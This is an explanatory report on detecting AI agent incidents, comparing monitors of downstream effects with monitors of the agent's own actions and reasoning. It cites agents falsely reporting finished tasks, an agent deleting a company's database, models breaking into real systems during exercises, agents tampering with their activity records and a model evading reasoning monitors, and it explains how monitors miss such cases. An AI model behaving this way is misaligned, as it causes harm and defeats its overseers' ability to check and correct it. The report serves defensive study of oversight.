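# Detecting AI Incidents from Their Effects: Misses, False Alarms and Delay

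## What an effect-based monitor sees

An effect-based monitor detects AI failures from their consequences. It measures something outside the AI system, such as network traffic, customer complaints, database records or spending, and raises an alarm when the measurement moves far enough from its usual level. A direct monitor instead reads the AI system's own inputs, reasoning, outputs and actions. The choice between them has become more urgent as companies hand work to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. An agent can spend money, delete files or contact strangers' computers before anyone has looked at what it is doing.

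An imaginary company runs several hundred agents that write code, read documentation and order supplies, so they connect to computers across the internet all day. Each hour, a program at the boundary between the company's network and the internet counts how many hosts (computers with a network address) the agents contacted that none of them had contacted before. The count averages 40, but one morning it reaches 75. The company can't tell from the count alone whether an agent is probing other people's servers for a way in or a team has started a research project that sends the agents to unfamiliar websites.

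### From fault to harm

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes a fault (a defect or other cause of an error), an error (a wrong internal state) and a failure (incorrect service). Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes these as a chain: an activated fault produces an error, the error propagates until it becomes a failure, and the failure of one component causes a fault in the next.

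For AI agents, it helps to trace the chain through four links: fault, action, effect and harm. Suppose the fault is that one of the company's agents has no reliable safeguard against instructions hidden in web pages. The agent reads a page whose hidden text tells it to look for vulnerable servers, and it starts a scanning tool, which is the action. The effect is a burst of connections to unfamiliar hosts, along with failed logins on other people's machines. Harm follows if the agent gets into one of those machines and copies its owner's customer files.

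A direct monitor observes the first two links. It could flag the hidden text as the agent reads it, the agent's reasoning about what to do next, or the command that starts the scan. The connection counter observes the third link. It holds no information about prompts or reasoning, and it works the same way whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a software bug or a badly worded task. However, a count of 75 does not identify the agent responsible, so the counter cannot by itself provide attribution, which means tracing an effect back to the AI system that caused it.

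Whether something counts as an action or an effect depends partly on the observer. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by the engineers who keep Google's services running, gives the example of a slow database. Slow reads are a symptom for the database team to explain, but for the team that runs the website on top of it, they are the cause of a slow site. Similarly, the burst of connections is a symptom for the network staff of the company running the agents and a cause for the owner of the invaded server. The counter is effect-based because it sits outside the AI system.

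Conventional software monitoring can miss a failure at every stage. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes silent failures, in which a machine-learning system stays available and returns technically valid responses, with no error message, while the quality of its work declines. In the paper's example, a recommendation model's measured accuracy holds steady while its users grow less satisfied. This failure shows only in the application and business layer, where people use the output.

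### Other effects, other observers

Complaints are the oldest effect of this kind. The company's support desk receives complaints from its own customers, but the owner of a scanned server may complain to an internet provider, to the police or to nobody. People still catch much of what automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which humans reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services.

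Whoever runs a database can see that records were altered if someone compares it with a backup or an expected total. If an agent wrongly changes an outsider's account, that person may not notice until they next log in. Spending shows up in the records of the finance department, the cloud provider and the bank, but at very different times. A card issuer can see a payment within seconds, while an accountant may not see it until the monthly statement.

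These observers rarely share what they know. Sidhu and colleagues note that signals of one incident can be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, so no single actor sees them all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares the problem to pesticide poisoning in the United States, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments each have some of the information and pass reports to one another. A company may therefore be unable to measure an effect its agent caused, even when others can.

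### Misses, false alarms and delay

To turn its count into a monitor, the company needs a baseline and a threshold. The baseline describes how the count behaves when nothing is wrong. Here the count averages 40 new hosts an hour and falls between 30 and 50 in about two thirds of hours. A better baseline would allow for the time of day and the day of the week. The threshold is the value at which the monitor raises an alarm, which the company's engineers set at 60.

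If an agent scans outside servers and the count stays below 60, the result is a miss, an incident without an alarm. If the count passes 60 because of the new research project, the result is a false alarm. False alarms take up staff time and also lead to misses. Google's chapter describes a period when the team behind Bigtable, an internal storage service, received so many alerts that it often overlooked the problems that affected users.

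Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the alarm. Suppose the agent reads the hidden instruction at 9:00, spends two and a half hours preparing tools on its own machine, and contacts its first outside server at 11:30. The hourly count closes at 12:00 and the alarm sounds. The delay is three hours, of which two and a half are effect lag, the time before there is anything to measure. Counting every minute could shorten the last half hour, but no change to the counter or its threshold would shorten the effect lag.

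The base rate is the share of monitored cases, here hours, that contain a real incident. It is presumably small for most companies. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real incident. If staff investigate twenty alarms in a month and only one points to a real incident, precision is 5%. By Bayes' rule, precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, so the same counter can have good precision at one company and poor precision at another.

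### Why moving the threshold is not enough

Signal detection theory explains why a threshold cannot remove both misses and false alarms. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s and have since applied it to radiologists, baggage screeners and medical tests. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* explains the problem with two overlapping curves. One shows how often each reading occurs when there is no signal, and the other shows how often it occurs when there is one.

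In the running case, the number of new hosts in a normal hour follows a bell curve centered on 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose that every incident lasts one hour and adds 20 new hosts on average, so that counts in incident hours follow a curve of the same width centered on 60. The curves overlap, so a count of 52 could easily come from either, and any threshold will have some normal hours above it and some incidents below it.

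| Alarm when the count reaches | Normal hours with a false alarm | Roughly how often | Incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 12 a day | 2.3% |
| 50 | 15.9% | 4 a day | 15.9% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 1 every two days | 50% |
| 70 | 0.13% | 1 a month | 84.1% |

By choosing 60, the engineers get a tolerable number of false alarms but miss half of all incidents. Each step down the table reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

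Only better information reduces both misses and false alarms at once. Heeger measures this information as d′ (read "d-prime"), the separation between the two curves divided by their spread. Here d′ is 20/10, or 2. Suppose the engineers find that much of the hourly variation follows the working day, and start comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. If that halves the spread to 5, d′ rises to 4, and an alarm set at ten hosts above the expected count misses 2.3% of incidents and gives a false alarm in 2.3% of normal hours, compared with 15.9% for each before. Using a measurement on which incidents stand out more, such as failed logins at new hosts, could also raise d′ by moving the curves apart.

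Where the threshold belongs, for a given d′, depends on how rare incidents are and what each mistake costs. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter with the same title, derives the best position, measured in standard deviations above the normal average:

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln(odds against an incident) + ln(cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

If d′ is again 2 and one hour in a thousand contains an incident, the odds against an incident in any given hour are 999 to 1. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the two logarithms cancel and the best threshold is 50, halfway between the curves. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold is about 61.5, even though the company will then miss about 56% of incidents. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the best threshold falls to about 38.5, and the alarm sounds in more than half of normal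 hours. The threshold should therefore be higher when incidents are rarer, but lower when they are more severe. Landy notes that baggage screeners and radiologists face this same conflict, and that people choose thresholds badly when signals are rare.

A monitor's record also means little unless it includes both misses and false alarms. In Heeger's example, a commission reviewed 10,000 medical cases in Boston and judged that doctors had handled 100 of them very badly. Patients had sued in only 20 of those 100, and some critics concluded that there were too few lawsuits, but nobody can judge that without knowing how many patients sued over the other 9,900 cases. Likewise, a vendor's count of the AI incidents its monitor caught isn't enough to judge the monitor without the number of alarms it raised on ordinary days.

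### When the definition of an incident is itself an effect

Counting misses requires a definition of an incident, and many official definitions are based on effects. *Name it to tame it*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard".

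The EU AI Act also defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report these incidents, and the deadline depends on the result. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines as two days for the infrastructure case, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

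Other definitions include events that occur before any harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, covers several kinds of realised harm, but also a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed. New York has adopted the same definition. Wei and Heim call their working definition "effects-based", but it includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Their label refers to classifying events rather than detecting them.

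The difference matters because a near miss may have no effect to measure. For example, an agent may try to delete the customer database and fail because it lacks permission. The records don't change and no customer complains. The agent's log records the attempt, and the database may also log the refusal, but that second log helps only if someone reads it. If four of ten failures in a year cause visible harm and the other six are near misses like this one, a monitor that catches only the four has missed no incidents under the OECD's wording, but 60% of them under a definition that includes near misses. This report uses the broader definition because a failure that happened to be blocked once may cause harm the next time, but this puts effect-based monitors at a disadvantage.

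### The state of practice

Monitoring of AI systems in use is at an early stage. In a March report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and judged best practices, validated methods and even common terminology to be "nascent". They list baselines and the thresholds for deviation from them as a gap. Workshop participants were unsure who should monitor and what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly. The report covers only AI systems and the components around them, not measurements of wider social or economic effects.

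There is also little evidence that existing monitors work. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of them evaluate it in live production, and 45 offer no formal evaluation, so published miss and false alarm rates from real deployments are scarce.

### Three positions

Some engineers would put most of the effort into watching effects, or symptoms. *My Philosophy on Alerting*, which Ewaschuk wrote from experience as an engineer at Google, calls cause-based alerts "bad (but sometimes necessary)", and Google's later chapter also advises spending much more effort on symptoms than on causes. An alert on a symptom calls a person only when something is already wrong. By that standard the new-host count is a doubtful alarm, because a rise is odd but harmless by itself, although the chapter allows more latitude for narrow security checks.

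A second approach is to monitor the AI system itself. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, argues for automated monitors that follow an agent as it acts and can halt it. The report focuses on actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and deleted records, for which an alarm after the effect comes too late.

The remaining option is to combine measurements from inside a system with tests from outside. Google's engineers do this, relying heavily on internal measurements and adding a few critical outside tests. Sidhu and colleagues similarly consider automated detection from an AI provider's own data necessary but insufficient, because some diffuse harms come to light only when the people affected report them.

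Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether a measurable effect usually appears before serious harm or at the same time, and whether the most important failures have effects large and concentrated enough to stand out from normal daily activity. Direct monitoring depends on whether agents leave complete and honest records, and Partnership on AI has found that the software frameworks now in use do not consistently produce the records that companies need. Effect-based monitoring depends on how far a baseline can cut false alarms when incidents are rare, and on how long that baseline stays accurate as the agents' work changes. The case for paying for both depends on whether the two kinds of monitor miss different incidents, because a second monitor that misses the same ones adds mostly cost and false alarms.

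## The case for watching effects

The argument for watching effects comes mainly from the engineers who keep large websites running. They take turns being on call, when an automatic message, called a page, can wake them at any hour. After seven years of this work, Ewaschuk argued that every page should report something real and urgent that the recipient can act on, because a person can respond with urgency only a few times a day before fatigue sets in. Ewaschuk considers an alert broken if it is right less than half the time (a precision below 50%), and thinks that even one that is wrong 10% of the time should be reconsidered.

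On this view, the way to reach that precision is to alert on symptoms, which are problems that users of the service would notice. Users care about a few things: whether the service works and gives correct results, whether it is fast, whether their data are complete and up to date, and whether particular features work. Google's monitoring chapter describes the symptom as "what's broken" and the cause as "why". For example, if strangers can read private files, that is a symptom, and the cause may be a software update that lost the access rules.

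Engineers still need to know the causes to diagnose a problem. Ewaschuk recommends that a page about a symptom also list, one per line, any known causes that the monitors currently detect. A page about failed requests might list a database server that is down and a cleanup process that has fallen behind. The list shows the engineer where to look first, though neither cause would have triggered a page by itself.

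### Unknown causes, familiar symptoms

Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in a large system. If users can't reach their data, the cause may be a failed database server, a network failure, an overloaded processor, or something no engineer has thought of. An alert on failed requests for user data covers all of these. Ewaschuk argues that because engineers need that alert anyway, a separate alert on the database server mostly adds a second message about the same event and another alert to maintain.

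Lerner and Abrams, two engineers at Google Maps, report that as their organisation got better at meeting its reliability targets for servers, most of the incidents that affected users did not show up as a missed target. Many could not be detected from the servers at all. For example, a new version of the phone app could break an important feature while every server behind it worked normally. A large outage may also occur without any single component failing, and Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* to such outages.

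Google now also looks for signs of outages in what its users write. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write in *AI in SRE* that conventional measurements detect only known kinds of failure, because engineers tend to add each alert after something has gone wrong. Their system, Detectr, uses a language model to collect complaints from social media, support cases and forums, discard the irrelevant ones, group the rest and write a report for the responsible team. *AI in SRE* credits Detectr with sparing customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total, a figure that doesn't account for any false alarms.

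### Causes that harm nobody

Many causes never produce a symptom. A database server may be unavailable because engineers are replacing it, or another server may take over so quickly that no user notices. Rabenstein (2016) makes the same point in *Alerting for Distributed Systems*, a talk about the music service SoundCloud: a machine being down "happens all the time", and a processor running at full capacity may be good or bad.

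Suppose processor load at a company is high forty times a month and slows the website two of those times. An alert on high load has a precision of 5%, a tenth of Ewaschuk's minimum. An alert on slow pages catches both slowdowns, along with any that have other causes, and does not fire during the other thirty-eight busy periods. Engineers could write exceptions to the load alert for the harmless cases, but they would have to revise them whenever the system changed.

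Alerts on individual faults become harder to maintain as systems grow. According to Google's chapter, early in Gmail's history an alert fired whenever the scheduling software dropped a single task. Gmail already had many thousands of tasks, each serving a fraction of a percent of its users, and the team found the alerts impossible to maintain.

### A failure that no single service shows

Effects can also reveal a failure that is too small to notice at any one of its sources. Suppose an online shop's checkout calls three services, which read the basket, check the stock and take the payment. Each normally fails 0.1% of its requests, and the engineers have set an alarm on each at 1%. One morning all three failure rates rise to 0.5%. No alarm sounds, because each rate is only half the threshold.

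A purchase, however, succeeds only if all three requests succeed. If the services fail independently, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances, as AWS's *Availability with dependencies* explains for any system that needs all its parts:

0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.985

About 1.5% of purchases therefore fail, enough to trigger an alarm set at 1% on failed purchases. If the three services always failed on the same purchases, only 0.5% of purchases would fail. The failure rate rises when a purchase depends on more services. *The Calculus of Service Availability* puts the usual number of critical dependencies at five to ten, and if ten services each failed 0.5% of requests, 4.9% of purchases would fail.

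Watching purchases has a statistical advantage over lowering the three service thresholds. When all three services get worse together, failed purchases rise about three times as much as failures at any one service. If the services' ordinary fluctuations are independent and equally large, the normal spread for purchases is only the square root of three, or about 1.7, times the spread for one service. The separation measure d′ therefore also grows by a factor of about 1.7, from 2 for each service to about 3.5 for purchases.

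The advantage reverses when only one service gets worse. Failed purchases then rise no more than failures at that service, but the spread is still 1.7 times as wide, so d′ falls from 2 to about 1.2. Counting failed purchases therefore works well for finding several small faults that occur together, but poorly for finding one small fault alone.

A lot also depends on which effect engineers watch. The number of requests is easy to graph, but according to an article in ACM Queue, the graph can keep its usual daily shape while error rates of 0.1% to 3% drive users away. Averages can mislead too. In an example from *Product-Focused Reliability for SRE*, by Crous, Roth and Hurd, a database completes 98% of its writes, but the 2% that fail include every attempt to save an email draft.

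### Evidence from outside the system

A customer whose payment fails knows it without seeing any server logs. Being able to notice failures this way matters even more with AI, because the companies and people who use a model usually can't inspect it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%), while outsiders had identified the other 456. This shows that people with no special access can detect AI failures in large numbers. The 5% figure may understate how much internal monitoring catches, because a company that finds and fixes a problem quietly may never appear in a public database.

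Outsiders sometimes notice problems sooner, too. In Google's podcast interview *The One with Denia del Cid*, an engineer describes a tool that searches customer support cases for signs of an outage and has found some outages before the usual alerts did. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) similarly argues for collecting reports from individual users of AI systems because these reports reveal problems nobody knew to look for.

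Watching effects also avoids relying on the system's own account of what it did. Rabenstein notes that a server's report of its own speed may be wrong, whereas the program that called the server can measure how long it waited. This difference matters more with AI agents because they describe their own actions in fluent English.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished tasks when they haven't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the airline's database contains no refund. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, the agents failed 1,730 times, and 616 of those failures were false claims of success. Such claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests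 that checking may have made the difference, but Advani does not claim that it did, because telecom was the only domain that allowed it.

Advani then asked five language models to judge from the transcripts whether the agent had succeeded. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, apparently because the judges took confident closing statements as evidence of success. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled in a similar way. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83, so the transcripts did contain useful evidence. But a company can check the database to see whether a refund exists, however persuasive the agent was.

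### When AI fails fluently

Conventional software often fails with an error message or a crash, but AI systems can turn an error into plausible prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an example from a personal assistant that runs about forty scheduled jobs. A malformed character in some scraped text caused a request to fail, and another program saved the resulting error messages as if they were data. A language model meant to find patterns in the data then wrote a confident analysis of an imaginary "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant delivered it in a routine digest.

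Over eight weeks Wu documented 22 silent failures, incidents in which the assistant failed while its automated checks reported no problem. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 tests and 827 further checks, but a person caught about 70% of the failures by reading the output as a user would. The tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught would not have counted as silent. This is a single small system, and the people who run it classified its failures. Even so, the result fits the argument about unknown causes, because a reader can notice that a digest seems shallow or never arrived without knowing anything about malformed characters.

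The analogy with web services also has a weakness, because success is harder to test for an AI system. The test for a web request is fairly clear, since the server should return a code that means "OK" and the reply should arrive in time. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that monitors apply the same test to language models, so they count a reply as a success even when its meaning is wrong. Software engineers have decades of shared practice in monitoring large systems but no established way to monitor whether an AI system's answers make sense. Google's chapter had already noted a version of this problem, in which a server returns "OK" with the wrong content and only a test of the whole system will detect it. Such a test needs a known right answer. An engineer knows what a test customer's basket should contain, but there may be no agreed answer to a question about business strategy or a request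 to summarise the news.

Errors in an agent's tools raise the same difficulty. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes an agent that asks an outside service to count the samples meeting two conditions. The service's documentation gets the name of one condition slightly wrong, so the service ignores that condition and returns a count based only on the other. The reply is well formed and internally consistent, so no check of the reply alone can reveal the mistake.

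One remedy is to have a program read the content, as *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, tries to do. But such a program monitors the AI system's output directly. An effect-based monitor has to wait until someone complains, reverses a decision or loses money, and a reader who believes an invented analysis may never complain. The analogy with web services is therefore strongest for tasks that leave a checkable record, such as refunds and bookings, and weakest for advice and analysis. Checking those records can also take time. Crous and colleagues put the delay for server measurements at seconds to a few minutes, but tests that combine records from several systems often run only once a day or every few hours.

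### Problems that have not begun

The engineers who favour monitoring symptoms concede that it is of little help before a problem starts, and Google's chapter calls monitoring from the outside "fairly useless" for imminent problems. A disk that is 99% full works as well as an empty one, so users notice nothing until it runs out of space. Ewaschuk adds that the effect of a known cause can be too small to see. If a service normally fails 0.01% of requests and a recurring fault affects 0.001%, ordinary variation hides the fault, and the simplest solution may be to alert on the fault itself.

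They reply by keeping a few alerts on causes, which Google limits to "very definite, very imminent causes". Ewaschuk suggests paging someone when a service has used more than 80% of its quota and will run out within four hours at the current rate. The rate matters because, as Rabenstein shows, an alert with a fixed threshold of 85% will go off for a disk that has stayed safely at that level and may come too late for one that is filling quickly.

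Davidovič and Beyer (2019), in *Reduce toil through better alerting*, are more open to cause-based alerts. They write that these "aren't wrong" and recommend adding them once a solid set of symptom alerts is in place. If symptom alerts missed more than one or two of a team's last ten incidents, they advise improving those alerts before adding others. They also acknowledge that engineers have mostly designed alerts from opinion and conjecture, without measuring which designs work best, so the case for symptom alerts rests more on long experience than on controlled comparisons.

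For AI agents, the case for watching effects depends on how many causes are definite and imminent enough to be watched directly. A command to delete the customer database clearly is, because the harm follows within seconds and may be permanent. A web page with suspicious instructions is less definite, since the agent may ignore them. If only a few kinds of action resemble the delete command, a company can watch effects and treat those actions as exceptions. If agents can do serious damage in many ways before anyone outside notices, the exceptions will make up most of the monitoring.

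## The case for watching the AI system itself

A coding agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's entire production database and all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Because the deletion took nine seconds, a monitor that tests the database once a minute would have had only a 15% chance of running a test before it finished, and some of the data would probably have been gone by then. The monitor could have shortened the outage, but only a check on the command before it ran could have prevented it.

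Engineers who prefer to watch symptoms would accept a check on the delete command as an exception. Supporters of direct monitoring reply that agents now take too many such actions to treat them as exceptions. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for editing files, running code or making payments grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

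### Stopping an action before it runs

An alarm prevents harm only if there is still time to act on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a monitor that checks the actions of the company's programming agent before they run. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the user's project. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that receives the user's messages and the proposed action. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again at greater length. When an action is blocked, the system gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and calls the user.

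In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the monitor blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Automatic blocking also makes false alarms less disruptive. An engineer has to investigate each false alarm from the new-host counter, whereas a wrongly blocked agent usually loses one step and finds another way. At a rate of 0.4%, the monitor wrongly blocks about one in 250 harmless actions. By Landy's formula, less disruptive false alarms justify a lower threshold, so the monitor misses fewer incidents.

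The usual alternative is to have a person approve each action, which people do badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one approval request had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the gap is large, though Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

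### Knowing which agent to stop

A direct monitor reads a particular agent's session, so its alarm can include the agent's identity, the command and the instructions that led to it. After an alarm from the new-host counter, the imaginary company's network staff must search the connection logs for the source or stop every agent, including those doing legitimate research. After a direct monitor's alarm on the scanning command, they could pause only the agent that ran it, cancel its passwords and check what else it had done.

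Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the mistake that caused it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines monitors that try to identify the step at which an agent's failure became unavoidable. Always choosing the last step, without reading the session, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to how the failures had been labelled. On failures where replaying the session could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. High published accuracy may therefore be weak evidence that a monitor can find the cause of a failure.

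Attribution is also harder when a failure results from several agents acting together. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that roughly 700 OpenAI agents worked together in a breach in the summer of 2026, and that none of them looked suspicious individually. A monitor that reads one session at a time can miss such an incident even if it has a complete record of every session. When agents from different companies work together, each company may hold only some of the records.

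### Matching the monitoring to the risk

Partnership on AI argues for real-time failure detection partly because an AI agent's mistake can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually causes harm only after a person relies on it. The moment when an agent acts is therefore an important time to monitor and intervene. Partnership on AI also argues that safety-critical industries have shown that failure detection can reduce harm.

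Since monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, Partnership on AI ties the amount of it to three properties of the agent:

- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. They are high for an agent that handles financial data, affects someone's health or can create legal liability, and low for one that schedules meetings or summarises documents.
- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in an isolated test environment is reversible.
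- Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed procedure, and one error can lead to others.

At the imaginary company, an agent that summarises documentation would need little monitoring under this scheme. The agents that order supplies would need a check before each payment, and more checks if they could also choose new suppliers and remember them. Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure. For example, opening a customer file and posting to an outside website may each be harmless, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data.

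*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that thresholds could also become stricter during a session as risk accumulates or the next action becomes harder to undo. In Landy's framework, both make a miss more harmful, so the best threshold falls.

According to Srikumar and Nguyen, companies choose what to monitor based on engineering budget rather than risk. They propose monitoring the riskiest deployments first and note that cost need not rule out broad coverage. Anthropic cut the extra computation required by one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

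A common objection is that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of watching them. An agent without permission to delete the database can't delete it, however badly it reasons. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that restrictions matter but answer that they work only against failures someone has predicted. Engineers make the same argument for watching symptoms, and it also counts against direct monitors that check only for listed kinds of action.

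### Anthropic's test of its own monitors

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. After finding the incidents in stored transcripts, Anthropic ran several monitors on the three main ones to learn which would have caught them.

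| Monitor | When it acts | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitors for escapes from a test environment | Before the action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers, which block prohibited hacking | During the session | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode | Before the action | Would have blocked two |
| Offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | After the session | Would have flagged two |

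These results support the claim that direct monitors can detect incidents early. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, the model reached the internet at about its 30th action and published malicious software at about its 1,400th, so a live monitor could have stopped it at any of well over a thousand actions in between. A count of outgoing connections might also have given early warning, since a sealed exercise should have none, but it could not have shown what the model was planning.

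The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The cyber classifiers reacted almost immediately, probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored the actions alone, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic does not use the classifiers in such exercises because they raise too many flags. They would have stopped the incidents by stopping the exercise, and there is little sign that they could distinguish permitted hacking from real attacks.

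Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes live monitors that block an attempt to escape a test environment, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic built them after discovering the incidents, so their success is better evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch a new kind of failure. The test of these monitors also used only transcripts of known incidents, so it can't show how often they raise false alarms.

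Auto mode blocked most of the actions in two incidents but only 7% in the third. Anthropic suggests that this session looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

The offline monitors had direct access to the system but missed one incident because they relied on the model's own account. The model had wrongly written that its environment was simulated, so the monitors judged the activity permissible.

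### Actions, results and stated reasons

People can also make the mistake of relying on what a model says it believes. In July Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September the company thought the models had been biased towards that conclusion despite strong evidence against it, and regretted relying on their stated beliefs.

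An agent's account can also be wrong because the agent failed to notice a problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools sometimes returned faulty results. The agents missed 41% of the faults that came without an error message, and in some of those cases their reports to the user smoothed over the inconsistency. A monitor that relied on such a report would probably miss the fault too.

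Supporters of direct monitoring reply that a monitor should judge the agent's actions and their results, as well as the reasons it gave. Anthropic designed auto mode partly on this principle and removes the agent's own messages so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and kept the actions and their results, the offline monitor did much better on the incident it had missed.

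But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss incidents. The same offline monitor would probably have missed another of the three incidents if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. One compromise would be to let stated reasons count toward flagging an action but never against it. This would presumably cause more false alarms, because some innocent explanations are true. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it tried giving auto mode only the actions, without even the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

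Some patterns in an agent's actions are informative even without an explanation. Arora describes an OpenAI agent that was collecting public data on medical spending and tried another route when a website refused it access. Arora argues that a monitor should treat this sequence as a warning sign. A program can detect it from records of the requests and refusals alone, but those records must be kept out of the agent's reach. According to Arora, about one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to tamper with their own activity records.

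A monitor could also measure the model's internal state. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites work in which such measurements predicted an eventual failure from the first round, much earlier than was possible from visible behaviour. These measurements may become more important if written reasoning becomes less reliable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its newer model has more control over what appears in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

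Better information about an agent's actions doesn't show what the agent was allowed to do, and a monitoring system, as Arora puts it, "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

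### Where nobody is watching

A direct monitor works only where someone has switched it on. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the classifiers and monitoring that the company normally uses to prevent misuse, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later acknowledged that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. OpenAI had likewise concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the highest risks.

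Coverage can also fail by accident, as in the eleven-month gap described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Developers leave smaller gaps on purpose when they monitor only a sample of traffic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's offline monitors read all internal traffic from some agent sessions but only 0.02% of traffic outside the listed categories. At 0.02%, even a perfect monitor would miss 4,999 of every 5,000 incidents that consisted of a single request. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

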